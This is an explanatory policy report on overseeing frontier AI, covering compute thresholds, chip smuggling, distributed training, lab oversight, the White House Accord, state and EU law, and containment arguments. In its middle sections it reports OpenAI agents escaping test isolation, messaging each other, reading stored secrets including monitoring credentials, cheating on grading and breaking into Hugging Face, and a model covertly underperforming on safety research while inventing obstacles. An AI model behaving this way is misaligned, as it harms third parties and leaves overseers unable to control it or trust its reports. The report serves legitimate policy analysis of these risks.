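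*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pre-training loss, so they were about equally good at predicting text. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Other models may show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its capability index became nearly twice as fast from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

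SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape the law by shifting compute to that stage. But an operation may add much more ability in one stage of training than in another, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in what they can do.

Compute that a model uses while answering doesn't count towards the threshold. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The user gets this higher success rate by paying for more answers, without the developer training the model any further. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the result, as it can in hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't.

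OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring pre-training loss instead of compute. Companies would agree on limits for how low the loss could go, and wouldn't cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls loss a good candidate for one measure, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute because gains in efficiency now drive so much of AI research.

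Loss reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, so a limit on loss wouldn't weaken over time as a compute threshold does. But Kaplan notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. GPT-4o and o3 would look almost the same on this measure. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, or to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

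### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

A legal threshold is useful only if a government can find the training runs above it. That depends partly on how many chips someone would need to hide.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 H100s could finish it in a little over three months. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same time with 3,000 chips.

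With cooling and other equipment, 30,000 H100s draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. A cluster a tenth of the size draws about 4 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres. Each tenfold gain in efficiency therefore makes an inspector's job harder, even if the law changes to keep pace.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China despite export controls. Less than 5% of these would be enough for a frontier training run of 10^26 operations, if one developer had them in one place. The chips presumably went to many buyers, so the total overstates what any one of them could train.

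Smugglers mostly rely on false paperwork. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. A Chinese developer can also rent advanced chips in another country, so a record of where chips are doesn't show who is using them.

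One proposed remedy is to verify chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a coded message, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. This could reveal that a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia was no longer in the country. It wouldn't show whether the chip was training a model or serving customers, and the method works only if nobody can extract the key.

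China also makes its own AI chips. American and Dutch export rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, so its manufacturers produce fewer and weaker chips. These can already train large models, however. In April 2025 Huawei researchers described a language model with 135 billion weights, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using about 8,000 of the company's own processors. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold.

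Export controls limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but they no longer prevent a determined company from training a model large enough for European law to treat as a systemic risk.

### Training across many sites

Someone who can't hide one large data centre might train a model across many small ones. This is difficult because the chips in a training run normally exchange their adjustments to the weights at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train by itself for up to hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, which reduces the traffic enough for an ordinary internet connection.

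In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights this way, using a trillion tokens and computers on three continents. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations. The Templar project followed in March 2026 with Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 5 × 10^23 operations, and its developers described the run as the largest of its kind.

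Covenant-72B's training compute was still 20 times below the European threshold and 200 times below the Californian one. But the compute used in the largest run of this kind had grown about eightfold in 16 months. If that growth continued, a run would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in just under two years, by which time the same compute would also produce a better model.

Large companies can already split training between a few big data centres connected by fast private links, as Google did for its first Gemini model in 2023. This doesn't help them hide much, since each site is still large. A secret project would have to buy 30,000 chips, spread them over about 30 sites of 1,000 each, staff the buildings and keep everyone involved quiet. Distributed training makes inspection harder, but so far it hasn't given small groups a way to build frontier models unnoticed.

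### Is compute still worth tracking?

Some people who favour international agreements on AI took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, a proposed agreement under which developers would publish their algorithms and governments would monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need much less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner.

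Replying to backslashN, a user called Vladimir Nesov correctly pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods might cut this threefold. If so, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. A run of that size needs tens of thousands of chips for months, so monitoring large clusters could catch an attempt to match the best models, but it would do less to stop people from matching the previous year's.

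Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite the low figures for individual models. Both can be true because most research compute goes on experiments, which produce the better algorithms that let final training runs use little compute. So a company's total compute may be a better guide to how fast it can advance than the size of any one run.

Others defend compute thresholds as a first filter that selects models for closer study and leaves the judgement of danger to later tests. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, a good definition under California law should let developers tell in advance whether it covers them, be simple, and let outsiders verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use before training begins, but it learns what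 the model can do only later.

Using a compute threshold as a filter is harmless only if something else catches the risky models it misses. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. California has a weaker safeguard. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and says that further legislation may then be needed.

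### What else could trigger a rule?

A law can also depend on the company, how it uses its compute, or what its models can do. An overseer needs different information for each.

| What triggers the rule | What the overseer has to see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owning or moving advanced chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | What the chip is doing |
| Compute used to train one model | The developer's count, checked against data-centre records | Efficient models, and compute used while answering |
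| A company's revenue or spending | Its accounts and those of its affiliates | Small firms that adapt open-weight models |
| Compute used for AI research | A log of every job the company's chips run | Research disguised as something else |
| Pre-training loss | The model before post-training, and a test text it has never seen | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Measured abilities | The model itself, without its filters | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

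Company-based rules are the simplest to apply. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. Auditors already know how to check spending, and a rich company wouldn't escape the rules by training more efficiently. But a thief with stolen weights, or a small firm modifying an open-weight model, would spend far too little to be covered.

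A more demanding proposal would track how each company uses all its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish breakdowns of their compute use, which an independent auditor would verify. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. Governments or the companies themselves could then cap the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid self-improvement by AI by about a year.

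The auditor would need to see detailed records of the company's computing. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database of every job the company runs, listing the hours of chip time and details such as the type of chip, user, model and data. They accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

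Someone would also have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. A company could call an experiment safety work and still learn from it how to train a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly including a job does less damage than leaving a loophole. They note that a rule could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does, but that would make no exception for safety research. They also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable unless one of them leads to a much better algorithm.

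Rules based on what a model can do come closest to addressing what people fear. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (October 2026) reported on a draft federal law from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Such a rule doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used, but a government would need strong evidence before it could act, and much of it would have to come from testing the model.

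A rule can also combine company size with the ability of a company's AI systems. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposed measure that would create a state commission to regulate AI companies above a certain size if their systems exceeded a level of ability set by the commission. The commission could adjust that level as models changed, without waiting for the legislature, but it would need staff who could measure ability well enough to defend its decisions in court.

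California's government is moving in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and before release. Under the proposals, the state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This would go well beyond SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving the state some power to check their claims.

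Testing a model during training requires access that no chip registry can provide. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models with the safety filters switched off, and enough compute and skill to find out what those models can do. They would also have to know the models exist. An inspector can find a data centre from its power supply, but would depend on the company to disclose which models are running inside it.

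## Why are the leading companies themselves hard to oversee?

Governments still learn most of what they know about frontier AI models from the companies that build them, including which models are running, what they are doing and what the staff know about them. There are only a handful of these companies, most of them are American, and their locations are well known. Governments could send inspectors to their offices, as they already do with banks, food factories and nuclear plants, but a visit would reveal little about the models because an inspector would mostly see people working at computers.

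### Models that never go on sale

A company can use a new model internally for months before selling access to it, or never sell access at all. The newest model is usually the best at writing code and running experiments. A model that seems too risky for millions of strangers may also seem safe enough for a few hundred employees.

Most rules apply only when a company releases a model, such as California's SB 53 requirement to publish reports. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, although a developer must notify the Commission once it knows a training run will cross the compute threshold. California does ask large developers for regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, but the developers assess those risks themselves.

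Internal use may also be a model's first realistic test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Outsiders learned about this because OpenAI decided to publish it.

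### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The next day it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives its own account of the incident. In May and June, it was training several research models it did not intend to release. It later tested one of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. Instructions and software barriers should have kept the agents offline and separate from one another. The agents got around the barriers, left each other messages, and searched other companies' systems for help with the test.

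| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not realise that agents are communicating |
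| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet after OpenAI rebuilds the service | Apparently nobody |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords online and break into its servers | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent | The public, but nobody knows whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect the two events | OpenAI |
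| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs about eight weeks before the company understood what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

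Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Only OpenAI had the records that connected the attack to its own test. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, outsiders might have suspected several companies without being able to prove which one was responsible.

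Even after OpenAI's announcement, the facts came out slowly and from different sources. A week later, an executive told Reuters that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology firm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the story. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, the White House was only monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The first legally binding demand that Axios mentions came from Alabama, whose attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

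OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI has been able to learn from the incident. Still, the gap in monitoring was an ordinary management failure that an outside inspector with a checklist could have found.

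A second disclosure followed on 25 September. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in ways the company had not expected. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything.

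Transluce, an independent AI research lab outside the company, made the more worrying discovery. It found traces on the open web of agents that appeared to come from OpenAI and had attempted a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

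Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Independent researchers can therefore catch some misbehaviour without a company's help if the agents leave public traces, but they can do much less about misbehaviour that stays inside a company's network.

OpenAI may not have been unusually reckless. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models had simply become capable enough for mistakes to affect real systems. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. The known damage was limited in every case, but each company largely determined for itself what there was to disclose.

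### Why tests miss dangerous behaviour

Suppose a government could demand any model it wanted to test. It could still miss behaviour that is rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in 1,000 tasks is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A company will nearly always have more evidence about its model than an inspector has. For example, if a model shows a certain behaviour in about one of every 10,000 tasks, an inspector would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day, if it was looking.

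Test results also depend on the setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An auditor who examined only the public product would therefore have seen very little of the behaviour that led to the break-in.

The exercises made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

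A model can also perform below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

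That is a drop of more than a third, but an outsider would find it hard to notice. An inspector who saw only the safety work would see a model succeeding 10% of the time on difficult tasks, which looks like ordinary incompetence. Even with the matched tasks for comparison, the inspector would need roughly 250 graded items of each kind before the gap reached twice its standard error, assuming the items were independent. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

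The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the finding does not apply to all advanced models. Astra's poorer work coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks Astra would often have been right to refuse openly. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause. Companies increasingly use AI to do safety research and monitor other AI, so an inspector who relies on that work has to trust the model as well as the company.

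### Expertise, money and divided loyalties

The people best able to find these problems mostly work for the companies. Most American federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but a public agency can't match even much smaller ones. It also needs enough computing power to test unreleased models.

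Nonprofit groups fill part of the gap. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They could presumably do this only because OpenAI gave them access to its records. A group that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company never asks the group to soften a finding.

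Governments have mixed motives too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration declared that America was in a race for global dominance in AI. A year later, there had been progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Also in July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government also stands to earn money from Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China.

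The task force now responsible for AI reflects both goals. It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and part of its job was to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The vice president has also said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

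The United States has faced this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. A government that is also a customer has some leverage, because it can refuse to buy from a company that hides problems, but it can use that leverage only if it finds out about the problems and has another supplier.

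### The White House Accord

The main American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name makes the accord sound more ambitious than it is. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Other accounts list xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

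The Accord's four layers are technical controls, monitoring by an internal team, outside audits, and board oversight. It is voluntary, although *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

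The original text had no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed on some in December. Each company promised to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

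One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that description. An auditor could usefully ask which internal tests ran without monitoring.

What auditors ask depends on who they are and what the companies hire them to examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The criticism is fair, though Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter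 rules for auditors.

The energy company Enron showed how badly such an arrangement can fail. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million from other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors, but the Accord has neither safeguard.

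### Government testers and binding laws

The American and British institutes that measured the lag of open-weight models, CAISI and AISI, also test closed models. They have better technical staff than most public bodies and can sometimes examine a model before its release, but their access depends mainly on the companies' agreement. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company and advise ministers or officials, who need some other power to act.

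Publishing a model's weights solves part of this problem. Neither institute needs Z.ai's permission to download GLM-5.2 and test it without filters. Open-weight models are therefore easier for a government to study than secret ones, but everyone else gets access to them at the same time.

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but a model kept inside a laboratory in California is much harder for the Commission to oversee.

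California's SB 53 gives the state less power but covers some activity inside the companies. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This helps when staff notice a problem weeks before anyone outside can. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of such an incident is narrow, covering mainly cases in which someone is killed or injured, or in which a catastrophic risk causes harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in may well not have qualified, even without the compute threshold.

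California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic would take in that much in about 18 minutes at its sales rate at the end of the first quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of a public case might deter a company more than the fine. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can compel a change | Are open-weight models covered? |
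|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors and a board committee see what falls within the audit | Nobody outside the company | Only those from the six signatories |
| CAISI and AISI testing | Government testers see models that companies share, and any model with public weights | Neither institute | Yes, they can test them without permission |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission, with fines and withdrawal from the market | Yes, with fewer paperwork duties below the systemic-risk level |
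| California's SB 53 | The public sees release reports; the state sees incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The attorney general, by seeking penalties for violations | Yes, but only above the compute threshold |

Most of the companies behind the best open-weight models are outside these American arrangements. The Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did not sign the Accord, and neither did Amazon. The EU can order a developer to stop offering a model, but the order doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, so EU supervision has to be effective before the model is published.

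### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies face little outside compulsion, so a lot depends on whether they hold themselves back. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

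Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait is unusual because it restricts use inside the company, where most laws have little effect.

The delay probably won't slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks.

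The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, but we have good reasons to expect a small effect. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and experiments matter more to progress than any one final training run. The chips that would have trained the new model can do other work in the meantime. Other companies can also carry on.

The delay may still be worthwhile for the company's own safety, since six weeks is long enough for useful security fixes. It also shows that a leading developer will accept some delay without an accident forcing it to. But Anthropic announced the delay three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, and waiting is easier for a company that is ahead. Anthropic chose the delay's length and exceptions, and no outside authority can hold it to either.

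OpenAI's experience suggests that a pause may not be enough to find the next problem. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to safety work and required monitoring of more tests. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, it reported that Astra had been quietly doing worse work on safety research.

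Self-restraint also depends on a company's leaders wanting it, so it offers no protection if they decide to misuse a model.

### Could institutions catch up?

Weak oversight is normal for a young industry. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the United States began licensing pilots and aircraft nationally only after a 1926 law. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. Flying on an American airline is now extremely safe.

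Finance followed a similar path. Many American companies voluntarily paid for audits before the stock market crashed in 1929, but investors could not count on them. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to disclose their finances, and created the SEC to enforce this. The White House Accord could likewise be the voluntary stage before a better system.

Medicine shows how quickly a government can act after a shock. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Within a year, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency could keep a drug off the market until the company produced convincing evidence, so it didn't need to understand chemistry better than the companies did.

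AI regulators could use the same method. A law could require a company to prove that its monitoring works before it runs a dangerous test, or give inspectors the right to see its internal incident records. Neither measure is physically difficult, whereas recalling published weights is. The six signatories moved quickly by historical standards, accepting outside audits, at least in principle, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in.

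Regulators may have less time to learn how to oversee AI than they had with aviation. Aviation took decades to become safe, and regulators learned from crashes that killed a limited number of people and from studying designs that stayed in service for years. A frontier model usually stays at the frontier for only a few months, and it may do its most dangerous work before there is a product to approve.

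Older regulators succeeded only after gaining legal powers to ground aircraft, punish false accounting or refuse drugs. The EU has begun to gain comparable powers over AI on the market. The United States, where most leading companies train and use their unreleased models, still relies mainly on company promises and state laws with small penalties.

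## Is AI a sharp break from earlier technologies?

People who think AI breaks with the past make two different arguments. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI will spread to almost everyone and that nobody yet knows how to contain it, which would shift power from governments to individuals and small groups. Other writers argue that AI could let a few people at the top of governments or companies rule without anyone else's help, leaving them with nearly all the power.

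### Why Suleyman thinks AI will be hard to contain

*The Coming Wave* (2023), which Suleyman wrote with the journalist Michael Bhaskar, covers both AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. In the excerpt that Rowe (2025) reproduces in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies at any stage". The book's argument goes roughly like this:

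1. Useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and their inventors soon lose control over what people do with them.
2. The more powerful a technology is, the more harm its spread can do.
3. A technology is especially hard to contain if it gives small groups outsized power (asymmetry), improves very fast (hyper-evolution), has uses almost everywhere (omni-use) and can act without a person directing it (autonomy).
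4. AI has all four features to an unusual degree.
5. So AI will spread unless people make an exceptional effort to stop it, and failing to contain it will do more harm than failing to contain earlier technologies did.

Suleyman supports the first premise with historical examples. Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and was horrified that most customers just wanted music. Gutenberg wanted to make money printing Bibles, but his press helped bring about the Reformation.

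These examples show inventors losing control, which is different from everyone losing control. Suleyman also mentions the makers of early fridges, who didn't know that the chemicals they used would damage the ozone layer. But governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, and production has almost stopped.

In a review of *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's university press, Worley reports that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a technology gets onto such a list only if people use it across most of the economy, which excludes any that a government successfully suppressed.

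The book cites the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing in Arabic script as one example of failed containment. Historians disagree about how strict the restrictions were, but the first Ottoman press to print Turkish books in that script opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's. A government would probably be very glad to delay a dangerous AI capability for even a tenth of that time.

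Suleyman's definition of containment is also very demanding. Nobody can close down nuclear weapons, so by this standard the world has not contained them, even though only nine countries have them. If almost no technology has met the standard, AI's failure to meet it would not distinguish it from earlier technologies.

Still, the first premise is probably right about technologies as useful as AI. No country kept electricity or the car to itself. Whether AI is harder to contain than they were depends on the four features.

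### Are asymmetry, omni-use and autonomy new?

Small groups could do disproportionate damage long before AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted thousands of machines, by a common estimate about a tenth of the internet. Morris was a talented programmer, but AI could let people with much less skill do similar things, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest.

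Defenders can use the same models, though, and a large company or government can run far more copies than a criminal can. So the spread of AI favours small groups only where attacking is easier than defending. Attacking is often easier in computer security, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all of them and then get the fixes to users. An attacker can also try again after a failure. The imbalance could be worse in biology, because vaccinating people takes longer than updating software.

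Electricity is the obvious precedent for an omni-use technology because, like AI, it transforms many other technologies. In *AI's Wave*, a review of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) describe his comparison of AI to electricity as the core of the book's analysis. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who reviewed the book for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, add the transistor as another precedent. It began as an electronic component and led to smartphones and social media.

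One important difference is that electricity needed a separately designed machine for each use, while one AI model can write a school essay, debug a program and explain how to grow bacteria without any redesign. A government could therefore set rules for X-ray machines without affecting toasters, but an AI regulator can't separate the dangerous uses by looking at the product. It has to rely on filters, on training the model to refuse, or on rules for users.

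Omni-use makes a ban on AI very costly, but it doesn't prevent supervision, as telephones and electricity showed.

Autonomy has precedents too. A landmine explodes without anyone deciding to set it off, and Morris's program spread much faster than he intended. Automated trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. But a landmine can't find another route to its target, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around the barriers between them and the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

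Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, stresses that OpenAI also failed to notice at the time that its agents were visiting government websites. AI differs most clearly from earlier technologies in that an agent can respond to an obstacle, and its developer may not have anticipated how. Uranium and encryption don't respond to export bans, so containing them meant controlling the people who wanted them.

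However, the break-in began inside one company, which could have stopped it with better isolation and monitoring. Autonomy therefore makes AI harder to supervise even when only one company has a copy. Suleyman's argument is mostly about what happens when many people have one.

### How fast is AI changing?

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer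 can check.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If that rate held while a legislature spent two years on a law, models could do tasks about 100 times longer by the time the law passed. The number of transistors on a chip, a famous example of rapid progress, doubled about every two years. The comparison is loose, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful, and a model that can do tasks twice as long may not be either.

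To calculate a time horizon, METR gives a model many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a human *t* hours and the model's horizon is *H* hours, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, chosen here for simplicity, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hacker who can retry may be content with 50%. A hospital or an air traffic controller isn't.

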